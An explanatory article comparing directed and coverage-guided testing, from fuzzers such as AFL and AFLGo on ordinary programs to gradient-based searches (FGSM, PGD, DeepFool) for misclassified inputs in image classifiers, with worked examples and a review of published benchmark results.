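# Directed versus coverage-driven testing of machine-learning models

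## How directed and coverage-guided testing work

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Testers can't run every input, so they need a rule for choosing. In directed testing, the tester specifies a failure or another condition in advance and generates or ranks inputs by how close they come to it. In coverage-driven testing, the tester generates or keeps inputs that exercise parts or states of the system that earlier inputs did not, without specifying a failure to look for. Engineers developed both methods on ordinary programs. Researchers have since applied both to machine-learning models, and they disagree about which one suits neural networks.

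Suppose a tester can run a model that reads handwritten digits 10,000 times. In directed testing, the tester takes an image of a 3 that the model reads correctly, with 8 as its second choice, and changes a few pixels at a time, keeping each change that brings 8 closer to being the top choice, until the model answers 8. The tester then does the same with the next image. In coverage-guided testing, the tester alters images more or less at random, keeps any that trigger activity inside the model that no earlier image triggered, and checks the model's answers along the way. Directed testing will probably find wrong answers sooner, but they may all be the same error, such as 3s read as 8s, and the tester learns nothing about faint or slanted digits without thinking to target them. Coverage-guided testing could reach the slanted digits, but it could also use all 10,000 runs on odd-looking images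 that the model reads correctly.

### Inputs, oracles and code coverage

A test input is whatever the system receives for one run, which is an image in this case and a file or a network message for many ordinary programs. The run is useful only if something, which testers call the oracle, decides whether the output is right. For digits, the oracle is usually a label that a person wrote, but it can also be a rule or a second model that performs the same task as the one being tested.

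Labels cost money, and 10,000 altered images would need 10,000 of them. A metamorphic relation, a known link between the outputs for related inputs, avoids some of that cost. For example, a 3 rotated by five degrees is still a 3, so if the model changes its answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Testers can detect this error without labelling the rotated image. The relation holds only within limits, because a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

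Code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing, is the standard measure of how much of ordinary software the tests have exercised. A coverage criterion defines what counts as covered. For example, a function might set z to x if x and y are both positive and otherwise leave z at zero. A single test with x = 1 and y = 1 executes every line, which gives full statement coverage. Full branch coverage also needs a test where the condition fails, such as x = 0 and y = 1. Stricter criteria cover each part of the condition separately, and the aviation standard DO-178B requires one of these criteria for the most critical aircraft software.

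Measuring coverage is useful because tests cannot find a bug in code they never run. However, running the code does not guarantee finding the bug. A line that divides by x fails only when x is zero, so a test suite can execute it a thousand times with other values and miss the bug.

### The loop of a coverage-guided fuzzer

Fuzzing means running a system on many automatically mutated inputs. Michał Zalewski released AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) in 2013, and most later fuzzers follow its pattern. AFL starts with a queue of one or more existing inputs, called seeds, which it changes to make new ones. It then repeats the following steps until someone stops it.

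1. Take the next seed from the queue.
2. Decide how many mutants to make from it. Fuzzing researchers call this number the seed's energy.
3. Make the mutants, by flipping bits, adding or subtracting small numbers, writing in boundary values such as zero or the largest possible integer, and deleting or copying blocks of bytes.
4. Run the program on each mutant.
5. If the program crashes, save the mutant for a person to look at. If the mutant reached new code, add it to the queue as a seed. Throw the others away.

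AFL identifies "new code" by adding a few instructions at each branch when it compiles the program. These instructions count how often a run makes each transition from one block of code to another. AFL sorts the counts into eight ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7, and so on up to 128 or more) and treats a mutant as new if it produces a combination of transition and range that no earlier run produced.

Step 5 makes the fuzzer powerful because it lets it save partial progress. Suppose a program checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time and rejects the file if any byte is wrong. Blind guessing would need about four billion attempts to get all four right. AFL needs roughly 256 to find the first byte. That mutant passes one more check, so AFL keeps it and searches for the second byte from there. Finding all four should take around a thousand attempts. In a well-known demonstration, AFL produced a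 valid image file from a starting input that was nothing like one.

Testers don't need to write an oracle here, because a crash is a failure whatever the program was supposed to do. They usually add a checking tool such as AddressSanitizer, which forces a crash whenever the program reads or writes memory it should not touch. People call AFL a greybox fuzzer because it gets a little information about the program's internals from those planted instructions, without analysing the code in depth. A blackbox fuzzer gets no such information, while whitebox tools do the full analysis and are slower as a result.

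### Aiming at a line of code

AFL spreads its effort over the whole program, but a tester sometimes has good reason to focus on one part. Heartbleed is the standard example. On New Year's Eve 2011, a developer added a little over 500 lines to OpenSSL, an encryption library of almost half a million lines. The new code sent a copy of an incoming message back to its sender, and it relied on the length the sender stated. If someone sent a one-byte message with a stated length of 64 kilobytes, the reply could contain up to 64 kilobytes of private memory. Nobody noticed the bug for two years. Böhme, Pham and colleagues argue in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2017) that a fuzzer pointed at the changed lines might have caught it when it was introduced. Wang, Zhou and colleagues give a more general reason to direct a fuzzer in *SoK* (2020), a survey of 42 directed fuzzers. They report that only 3% of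 the Firefox browser's source files have vulnerabilities, so a fuzzer that treats all code alike spends most of its time on sound code.

Böhme and colleagues built AFLGo, a version of AFL that takes a list of target locations, such as the lines a patch changed. It computes each seed's distance from those targets in three stages.

The first stage works on functions. AFLGo counts the calls on the shortest route from a function to each target function, and combines the counts d1, d2 and so on like this:

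function distance = 1 / (1/d1 + 1/d2 + …)

A function one call from one target and three calls from another gets 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. A function two calls from both gets 1. A plain average would give 2 in both cases, and the point of the formula is to favour code that is really near to something. (The paper calls this a harmonic mean. Strictly it is the harmonic mean divided by the number of targets.)

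The next step assigns a distance to each basic block, a stretch of code with no branch inside it. A target block has distance 0. If a block calls one or more functions from which a target is reachable, its distance is ten times the smallest of those functions' distances. For any other block, the calculation adds the number of steps to each of those calling blocks to that calling block's own distance, and again combines the results through reciprocals.

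Last, the seed. AFLGo runs it, notes which blocks the run passed through, and averages their distances:

seed distance = sum of block distances along the run / number of blocks in the run

AFLGo then rescales the result so that the closest seed so far has d = 0 and the furthest has d = 1. The slow part, tracing routes through the program, happens once at compile time. While fuzzing, AFLGo only adds up stored numbers, so it keeps nearly all of AFL's speed.

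An obvious next move would be to mutate only the closest seed. That goes wrong when the short route is a dead end: a seed may sit two steps from the target behind a condition that no input can satisfy, while the descendants of a more distant seed could get there the long way round. AFLGo therefore borrows simulated annealing, a search method that takes its name from the slow cooling of metal. The search starts "hot", when distance hardly matters, and cools until distance matters a great deal. With t for the time elapsed and X for a switching time that the user sets:

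temperature T = 20^(−t/X)

priority p = (1 − d) × (1 − T) + 0.5 × T

mutants made = AFL's usual number × 2^(10 × (p − 0.5))

At the start T is 1, every seed has priority 0.5, the multiplier is 1, and AFLGo behaves exactly like AFL. As T falls towards zero the closest seed ends up with 32 times AFL's usual number of mutants and the furthest with a thirty-second of it. For the Heartbleed experiment the switching time was 20 hours out of 24. With that setting the formulas give these multipliers:

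| Time elapsed | Temperature | Closest seed | Furthest seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 minutes | 0.95 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| 1 hour | 0.86 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| 5 hours | 0.47 | 6.2 | 0.16 |
| 10 hours | 0.22 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 20 hours | 0.05 | 27 | 0.04 |

The table shows AFLGo shifting gradually from exploration to exploitation, with a strong preference for close seeds well before the halfway mark. Descriptions of AFLGo often simplify this to 20 hours of exploration followed by 4 of exploitation.

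### What AFLGo gained

AFLGo exposed Heartbleed in 19 minutes and 19 seconds on average over 30 runs, while Katch, a symbolic execution tool, had found nothing after a day in the same test. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions along a path through the program as constraints, and uses a solver to compute an input that satisfies them.

This famous result is weaker evidence for aiming than it seems. According to the table, at 19 minutes AFLGo was giving its closest seeds only 18% more mutants than AFL would have, so it was still very nearly AFL. Böhme and colleagues report no run of plain AFL on Heartbleed. The comparison does show that running thousands of inputs a second can beat solving constraints carefully. The gap was much smaller on a larger set of patches, which Katch's developers had used in their original tests. Of 810 changed blocks that the existing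 tests did not reach, AFLGo reached 223 and Katch 198. Only 139 of these were reached by both, so running both tools would have reached 282.

A direct comparison with AFL gives better evidence for aiming. The task was to reproduce known crashes, using the function calls from the crash report as targets, in 20 runs of up to eight hours for each bug. On the image library LibPNG, AFLGo was between 3 and 11 times faster on the three bugs tried. On Binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs, it was usually 1.5 to 2 times faster, but it was slower than AFL on two of the seven bugs. Both tools reproduced one of those two bugs in under two minutes, and most runs of either tool failed to reproduce the other.

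The 11-fold figure deserves some suspicion. It comes from a bug that AFLGo triggered in 26 seconds and AFL in four and a half minutes, in an experiment with a seven-hour switching time. After 26 seconds, the multiplier for the closest seed was about 1.01. A 1% shift in effort seems unlikely to produce an 11-fold gain, so the cause probably lies outside the annealing schedule.

AFLGo also found 26 new bugs when Böhme and colleagues directed it at recent changes in seven open-source projects that Google's continuous fuzzing service already covered. Some came from incomplete fixes. For instance, developers of the XML library LibXML2 had fixed a bug in the HTML parser but left it in the XML parser. Directing a fuzzer at recent fixes is therefore sensible, whatever the average speed-up.

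### The 2025 re-test

Directed fuzzing became a busy research field after 2017, and each new tool came with figures showing that it outperformed the previous one. People who fuzz software in production rarely adopted these tools. Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues reviewed a dozen of them in *LIBAFLGO* (2025) and found three problems with the figures.

Almost all the tools were based on AFL or AFLGo, or used AFLGo as a baseline, and neither program had received significant updates for years. Undirected fuzzers had improved in the meantime. One improvement, CMPLOG, detects when the program compares part of the input with an expected value, and writes that value into the input. Another runs the target repeatedly in a single process, which is much faster than creating a new process for each input. If a technique saves time in a slow fuzzer, its overhead can still exceed the time it saves in a fast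 one.

Evaluations of directed fuzzers have often left out build time. A directed fuzzer usually has to recompile the program for every new target, and some newer designs run hours of analysis during compilation. Geretto and colleagues counted six tools that did this kind of heavy analysis, and only two of the six papers tried to measure how long it took.

Timeouts were another problem. If a run stops after eight hours without finding a bug, we know only that finding it would have taken longer. Some papers dropped such bugs from the comparison. Others, including the AFLGo paper, counted the time limit as the time taken to find the bug and included it in the average. For one Binutils bug, AFL's mean of 7 hours 19 minutes comes from two runs that found the bug and eighteen that timed out, each counted as eight hours. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who outlive a study,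 and they handle it properly with survival curves and median survival times.

Geretto and colleagues then rebuilt the targeting rules of AFLGo and two later tools, Hawkeye and DAFL, on top of LibAFL, a modern undirected fuzzer. They added a fourth directed tool, Beacon, in its original form, and used LibAFL itself as the baseline. They tested the fuzzers on 40 pairs of a bug and a program entry point, taken from a benchmark that puts real past bugs back into current open-source software. Each fuzzer ran 16 times on each pair, for 24 hours each time, and build time counted.

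No directed rule beat plain LibAFL overall. The AFLGo rule came closest, with a statistically significant margin faster on one bug and slower on six, though three of those six bugs were found so quickly that a few extra seconds of build time made the difference. The newer, more sophisticated rules did worse than AFLGo's, and their build times explain much of the gap. OpenSSL took 14 seconds to build for LibAFL, 52 seconds for the AFLGo rule, about two hours for Hawkeye's and at least 35 hours for Beacon, which sometimes failed to build it.

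Results vary widely around the averages. On one bug in the PDF library Poppler, LibAFL had a median time of 20 hours, while the DAFL rule needed 14 minutes, all but about 20 seconds of which was spent building. On another Poppler bug, LibAFL took a quarter of an hour and the DAFL rule took a full day. Directed testing can therefore be much faster, but nobody could have predicted which of these two bugs it would find sooner.

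The choice of bugs is also open to a fair objection. The benchmark offered 138 pairings, and Geretto and colleagues kept the 40 that LibAFL had triggered in at least one of ten week-long trial campaigns. This filter would have removed any bug that LibAFL misses in all ten campaigns but a directed fuzzer finds in a day, and such a bug would justify using directed fuzzing. They defend the filter by arguing that a directed fuzzer only changes the order of the search and cannot reach code that an undirected one would never reach. That is true with unlimited time, but within a fixed budget the order of the search can determine which bugs are found.

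A likely reason for the spread is that the distance measure is a poor guide to how hard the target is to reach. In *An Empirical Study on the Distance Metric in Guiding Directed Grey-box Fuzzing*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) tried several definitions of distance in AFLGo on six known bugs and found no significant difference between them. Mutants were on average only 13% closer to the target than the seeds they came from. These distances count steps through a map of the code, but a single step can be trivial or nearly impossible. A block one step from the target counts as closer than a block five easy steps away, even if only one input in a billion passes the check at that step.

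Wang and colleagues distinguish fuzzers that target a location in the code from those that target a behaviour, such as using as much memory as possible. A behaviour-directed fuzzer scores each run by how much of the behaviour appeared and mutates the inputs that score highly. Searching for wrong answers from a neural network is much more like targeting a behaviour than targeting a location.

### Does covering more code find more bugs?

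Coverage-guided fuzzers have an excellent record, but there is evidence against using coverage to measure the quality of testing. The best known comes from Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They took five large Java programs with their developer-written tests and drew random subsets of the tests, a thousand at each of several sizes, for 31,000 test suites in all. They then made thousands of slightly broken copies of each program, for example by reversing a condition or changing a constant, and measured each suite's quality by how many of the copies it caught.

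Suites with higher coverage caught more of the broken copies, but much of this link came from size, since larger suites both cover more code and catch more faults. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault-finding fell to low to moderate. Stricter coverage criteria did no better than simple ones. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a short digest of the study by It Will Never Work in Theory, attributes most of the predictive value to the number of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find neglected parts of a program but advise against setting it as a target.

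Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), a group that includes Holmes, raised concerns about how the earlier study grouped suites by size, and their own experiments point to a very strong correlation. Holding size constant is also debatable, because a tester who sees a gap in coverage normally fills it by adding a test.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) report the largest experiment on fuzzers in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*. They ran ten fuzzers 20 times on each of 24 C programs, with each run lasting 23 hours, for a total of about 13 years of processor time. They used only real bugs, and two engineers helped reduce about 340,000 bug reports to 235 distinct bugs. They found a very strong positive correlation between how much code a fuzzer covers and how many bugs it finds.

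They then ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and again by bugs found. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.49 after a day of fuzzing and 0.38 after an hour (1 would mean identical rankings). Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with more coverage was worse at finding bugs on 10 to 15% of the programs.

These findings are compatible. Coverage and the number of bugs found both rise during a campaign, so they correlate, but a difference in coverage between two good fuzzers may come from code with no bugs. Bug counts are also an unreliable measure, because bugs are rare and finding many of them depends on luck. On Google's FuzzBench platform, a comparison by coverage agrees with a comparison by bugs better than a second, independent comparison by bugs does. For ordinary programs, then, new coverage is a good reason to keep an input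 but weak evidence that the program is well tested.

### What a classifier is made of

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A small digit classifier, for example, takes in 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28-pixel image. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network gives the right answers on a large collection of labelled images.

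The last layer of the digit classifier produces ten raw scores, called logits, one for each digit. The classifier predicts the digit with the highest logit. If an image of a 3 gets a logit of 6.1 for "3", 5.8 for "8" and less for everything else, the classifier predicts 3 by a narrow margin. If the logit for "8" were 6.2, the classifier would misclassify the image as an 8.

A neural network's computation involves almost no branches. Every image goes through the same multiplications in the same order, so a single image can bring code coverage close to 100%. Researchers therefore had to develop other coverage criteria for networks, such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. AFLGo's style of directed testing is also hard to apply, because it needs a target location in the code, and an error such as misreading a 3 can't be traced to a particular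 line.

A network provides a gradient, which AFL and AFLGo lack. The gradient of a logit gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the logit would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the layers computes the rates for all the pixels, and takes not much more computation than running the network once. In the earlier example, the "3" logit leads the "8" logit by 6.1 to 5.8. The tester computes the gradient of the "8" logit minus the "3" logit and finds, say, seven pixels where it equals 0.5. Brightening each of them by 0.1 should raise the difference by about 0.35, enough to close the gap of 0.3 and change the answer to 8. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, so in practice the tester takes a small step, computes the gradient again, and repeats.

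A crash either happens or doesn't, so AFLGo has to estimate how close an input came to its target from the program's call graph and control-flow graphs. A classifier's logits measure directly, on every run, how close an input is to getting a different label. But they can't be used to tell whether that label is wrong. If an altered image that the model labels an 8 also looks like an 8 to people, the label is correct. The tester needs an oracle, a separate way to determine the correct label, to recognize such cases.

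## The case for directed testing: misclassification as the target

Some researchers argue that testing a classifier is a directed task, and that measures of coverage or diversity are the wrong tools for it. In their view, testers rely on coverage when they can't describe a failure in advance, so they spread their tests out and hope that a few find one. A classifier has a single clear job, to label each input correctly, so any valid input it mislabels is a failure. The logits show how close each input is to being mislabeled, and these researchers would have testers rank inputs by that closeness, whether or not the inputs resemble earlier ones.

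### A failure as one inequality

Suppose a classifier gives an input x one logit for each class, written z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on, and suppose the correct class is c. The margin of x is the highest wrong logit minus the right one:

margin(x) = (largest z_j(x) with j ≠ c) − z_c(x)

The model misclassifies x if margin(x) > 0. This inequality fully defines failure, both for a model that classifies digits and for one that classifies X-rays. Ordinary programs have no comparable shared definition. The correct outputs of a compiler and a payroll system have so little in common that someone has to write a separate oracle for each.

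Research on making models more robust uses the same inequality. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) counts ties as failures too, so its condition is margin ≥ 0. It defines a model's vulnerability as the probability that a random change to a clean input meets that condition.

The margin also works with a metamorphic relation instead of a label. The tester replaces c with the model's answer on the unaltered image, and a positive margin then means the model changed its answer.

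### Simple operations and gradients

Fuzzers were designed for programs whose behavior is hard to predict because nested conditions, loops and pointers mean that changing one byte can send the program down a different path. Testers can't calculate which byte to change, so they rely on rules of thumb such as "keep whatever reaches new code". An image classifier has almost no branches, so supporters of directed testing conclude that it can be tested without heuristics built for complex program logic.

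This point proves little on its own, because ordinary programs also break down into simple machine instructions, and millions of simple steps can produce behaviour that nobody can predict. The more important difference is that a network is differentiable, so a tester can use the gradient to compute which small change to an input will move it closer to a failure.

### Forward scores: run the model

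The most direct way to use the margin is to run the model on every altered input and keep the one with the highest margin. This is called the forward margin score, after the forward pass, which is one ordinary run through the network's layers.

The forward loss score does the same with the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers minimise during training. To compute the loss, the tester first converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

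Here is an example with three classes, where class 1 is correct:

| | Logits | Margin | Probability of class 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (2.0, 1.2, 0.3) | −0.8 | 61% | 0.49 |
| Altered image | (1.4, 1.6, 0.2) | +0.2 | 40% | 0.93 |

Both scores rise, and the sign of the margin shows that the model now gets the image wrong. No single value of the loss separates right answers from wrong ones. With three classes, a loss below 0.69 guarantees a right answer, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. A loss above 1.10 guarantees a wrong one, because the correct class then has less than a third. Between those values, the answer could be right or wrong.

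The loss can even be higher for an input the model classifies correctly than for one it misclassifies. If the true class gets 40% and the other two get 41% and 19%, the model is wrong and the loss is 0.92. If the true class gets 35% and the other two get 32.5% each, the model is right and the loss is 1.05. Cases like this require several classes to have similar probabilities, so the two scores usually rank inputs in much the same way.

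### Backward scores: estimate from a gradient

Forward scores are exact, but they cost one run of the model for every candidate. The backward scores replace most of those runs with an estimate. They use a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the score as a straight line near the original input x:

estimated score at x′ = score at x + sum over pixels of (change in the pixel × gradient for that pixel)

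Suppose an image has two pixels, its margin is −0.8, and the gradient of the margin is (3, −4). Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 should add 0.3 to the margin, and darkening the second by 0.05 should add another 0.2. The tester can therefore estimate the new image's margin as −0.3 without running the model again.

The backward loss score applies this formula to the loss. For the backward margin score, the tester makes a separate estimate for each wrong class and takes the largest, because the closest wrong class may differ between x and x′. For a ten-class model, this takes nine gradients, compared with one for the loss score.

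Both scores are named after the backward pass that computes a gradient. The saving in computation is large when there are many candidates. With 1,000 altered versions of one image, forward scoring takes 1,000 runs of the model, while backward loss scoring takes one run, one backward pass and 1,000 short sums. For a 32-by-32 colour image, each sum has 3,072 terms, whereas each run of a network often used on such images involves all of its roughly 15 million weights.

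### Why the estimate fails for rotations

A straight-line estimate is accurate only near the point where the tester computed the slope. For example, the function x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1. The estimate from that point is 1.2 for x = 1.1, close to the true value of 1.21, but it is 5 for x = 3, where the true value is 9.

In networks whose neurons replace negative sums with zero, the logits are linear over short distances, so a linear estimate of a logit is exact until a neuron switches on or off and changes the slope. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its altered, misclassified version usually lie in different linear regions. It also reports more changes of slope along the direction an attacker would choose than along a random one.

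The estimate can still work, because a line made of many short pieces can be nearly straight if their slopes are similar. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tracked the target class's logit along straight lines from 1,000 test images to misclassified versions of them. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

Gradients are less informative about rotations, shifts and zooms, because an alteration that looks slight to a person can change many pixels completely. Moving a white vertical stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, one pixel to the right on a black background turns 20 pixels from black to white and 20 from white to black. The straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values is √40, or about 6.3. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.01 gives a distance of only 0.28. The gradient at the original image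 gives the effect of making a black pixel very slightly brighter, which is poor evidence about the effect of making it white.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how poorly gradients can work for finding rotations and shifts that make a model fail. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. One search followed the gradient for 200 steps, another tried ten random combinations and kept the worst, and the third tried all 775 points on a grid of 31 angles and 25 shifts. The table gives the model's accuracy after each search on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger images in a thousand classes).

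| Search | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (original images) | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Ten random tries | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift finds far more misclassifications than a 200-step gradient search. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that a grid search finds the most of these errors.

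The experiment tests the backward scores only indirectly, because it used the gradient for the angle and the shift instead of for individual pixels. That gradient should suit rotations better, which makes the result stronger evidence against gradients. The result is still compatible with directed testing in the wider sense, because the grid search also looks for a wrong answer, by running the model on every candidate as the forward scores do.

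### Mixed scores

A tester may want to try rotations and faint noise in the same campaign. With the mixed margin and mixed loss scores, the tester computes the size of each change, which takes almost no time, and compares it with a threshold ε. The tester runs the model to get an exact value if the change is larger than ε, and uses the gradient estimate otherwise. The estimates are on the same scale as the exact values, so the tester can rank all the candidates together.

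| | Based on the margin | Based on the loss | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Run the model, read the margin | Run the model, read the loss | Any change, if there are few enough candidates |
| Backward | Estimate the margin from gradients | Estimate the loss from one gradient | Small changes |
| Mixed | Run for large changes, estimate for small ones | Run for large changes, estimate for small ones | Both together |

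How well directed testing works depends heavily on the score used. In experiments by supporters of directed testing, the score suited to each type of change found more misclassified inputs than diversity measures did. On rotations, zooms and similar changes, however, the backward scores found fewer than several diversity measures did.

When the tester has a fixed list of candidates, the gradient only saves time, since with enough computing power the tester could run the model on all of them. But if the tester may distort an image by changing every pixel by any amount up to 0.01, there are infinitely many candidates. The tester can then use the gradient to calculate the candidate with the best estimate directly, without going through them one by one.

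### The best small step

If h is the gradient of the score and Δ is the change to the image, the estimated score rises by the sum of h_i × Δ_i over all the pixels. The tester wants the Δ that makes this sum as large as possible without exceeding the permitted size ε. The best Δ depends on how the tester measures size.

One common measure is the L2 norm, the ordinary length of Δ: square every pixel's change, add the squares and take the root. The permitted changes then form a ball of radius ε around the image. The sum equals the length of Δ times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. The length of Δ can be at most ε and the cosine at most 1, so the best step has length ε and points along the gradient:

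Δ = ε × h / (length of h)

It raises the estimate by ε times the length of h.

Another is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel. The permitted changes form a cube, and each pixel can use its full allowance without taking anything from the others. The tester should therefore brighten each pixel by ε where the gradient is positive and darken it by ε where the gradient is negative:

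Δ = ε × sign(h)

The estimate goes up by ε times the sum of the absolute values in h.

The two-pixel image from earlier has a margin of −0.8 and a gradient of (3, −4). With ε = 0.12, the L-infinity step is (0.12, −0.12). It adds 0.12 × (3 + 4) = 0.84 to the margin, so the predicted margin is +0.04 and the model should fail. The gradient has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the L2 step is (0.072, −0.096). It adds only 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, so the predicted margin is −0.2 and the model should still answer correctly.

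The L-infinity step succeeds because it is longer. Its Euclidean length is 0.12 × √2, about 0.17, and an L2 step of that length would also reach a positive margin. The gap widens with the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel digit, a corner of the L-infinity cube is 28 times as far from the original image as the surface of an L2 ball with the same ε, so the same ε allows much larger changes under L-infinity.

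The calculation also shows why random noise is a poor way to find these failures. If all 784 gradient values have the same size g, the sign step raises the score by 784 × ε × g. Changing each pixel by ε in a random direction raises the score by zero on average, with a typical change of 28 × ε × g up or down. The best of 1,000 random attempts would raise the score by about 12% as much as the sign step.

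### FGSM and PGD as directed tests

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies after someone has altered it slightly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which adds ε × sign(h) to an image, where h is the gradient of the loss. This is the best L-infinity step under the backward loss score.

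Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a simple model that tells 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.25. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM finds the worst permitted change for this model because the model's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, which makes FGSM's linear estimate of the score exact. The method is only an approximation for deeper networks, but it still worked on them, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

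One step can go wrong in a curved landscape. Suppose the gradient for some pixel is −4 at the original image but becomes +2 once the pixel is 0.06 darker. FGSM darkens it by the full 0.12 and loses part of what it gained. Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids this by taking many small steps:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the permitted distance.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
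3. Take a small step, using the sign of the gradient for an L-infinity limit or the gradient divided by its length for an L2 limit.
4. If the result lies outside the permitted region, move it to the nearest point inside. For an L-infinity limit, this means cutting each pixel's total change back to ε.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this the standard method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They found that the worst changes align less with the original gradient as the permitted distance grows, which is a good reason to recompute it. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. For each image, the runs ended at many different altered images, but with similar losses. They conjectured that no other method based on gradients alone would do much better.

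Later work still uses both methods in this form. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes FGSM as requiring little compute but tending to underestimate a model's vulnerability, and *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses the same two formulas for the PGD step.

In software testing terms, the original image is the seed, the loss is the score that directs the search, and the seed's label is the oracle, which remains correct as long as the change to the image is small enough. This connection is a large part of the case for directed testing, because attack researchers have spent more than a decade developing efficient searches for wrong answers, and testers can use them unchanged.

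*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) used a linear estimate of the margin to look for the smallest change that alters a model's answer. If the estimate were exact, the L2 distance to a rival class would be the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the gradient of their difference. In the two-pixel example, that is 0.8 / 5 = 0.16.

DeepFool computes this distance for every rival class, steps towards the nearest one and repeats until the model's answer changes. The nearest class is not always the runner-up. For example, a third class with a gap of 1.7 and a gradient of length 17 would be only 0.10 away. On small digit and photograph classifiers, DeepFool's changes were typically about a fifth the size of those FGSM needed, but each took several times as long to compute.

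### Searches that miss failures

If a directed search finds no wrong answer, either the model is right on every permitted input or the search was bad. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that bad searches are common. They re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers that proposed ways to make classifiers resist small changes to their inputs. All but two of the models did worse than the papers had reported, and for 13 of them accuracy under attack was more than ten percentage points lower.

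Croce and Hein blame part of this on the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 has this effect without changing the model's answers. On one published model, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and PGD was ineffective, but dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work much better.

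The margin avoids this problem because it uses the logits directly. On 43 models trained to resist L-infinity changes, Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.0% when guided by the loss and 49.5% when guided by the margin, where lower accuracy means the search found more errors. Scaling can still cause problems for the margin in extreme cases, so they also tried dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which lowered the average to 48.5%.

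Carlini and Wagner had already compared seven scores on 1,000 digit images, aiming each time at a chosen wrong class. They rated a logit margin best and cross-entropy worst, though their detailed results differ slightly from that ranking. With randomly chosen target classes and their preferred way of keeping pixels in range, cross-entropy succeeded every time but needed changes about 25% larger than the logit margin did. The same margin computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Probabilities barely change while the model is confident, so a search that follows them has little guidance at the start.

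The other fault Croce and Hein identify is PGD's fixed step size. Their version starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, so it explores before it exploits, much as AFLGo does. They combined two variants of it with two existing attacks, one of which uses no gradients, because papers that relied on a single type of attack had missed failures. Even a tester with a well-defined target therefore benefits from using more than one search method.

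An attack's performance also depends on its implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how closely it matched the best results any attack achieved. Croce and Hein's version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another.

### What the claim leaves out

Supporters of directed testing restrict their claim to misclassification, meaning wrong labels on inputs that people can still label. They don't claim that using their scores will find every defect in a machine-learning system, such as contaminated training data, wrongly initialised weights or misuse of a software library.

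They also accept that diversity is useful for other purposes, and fairness is their main example. If a face-recognition model works well for one group of people and badly for another, a test set drawn entirely from the first group will not reveal the problem. The tester needs images from every group, including groups in which no image looks close to being misclassified.

Estimating a model's accuracy is another such purpose. A tester who can label only 100 inputs and chooses those the model is closest to misclassifying will find many errors, but the error rate in that sample will be far higher than in normal use. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compares ways of choosing which inputs to label and recommends diversity-based methods for estimating performance.

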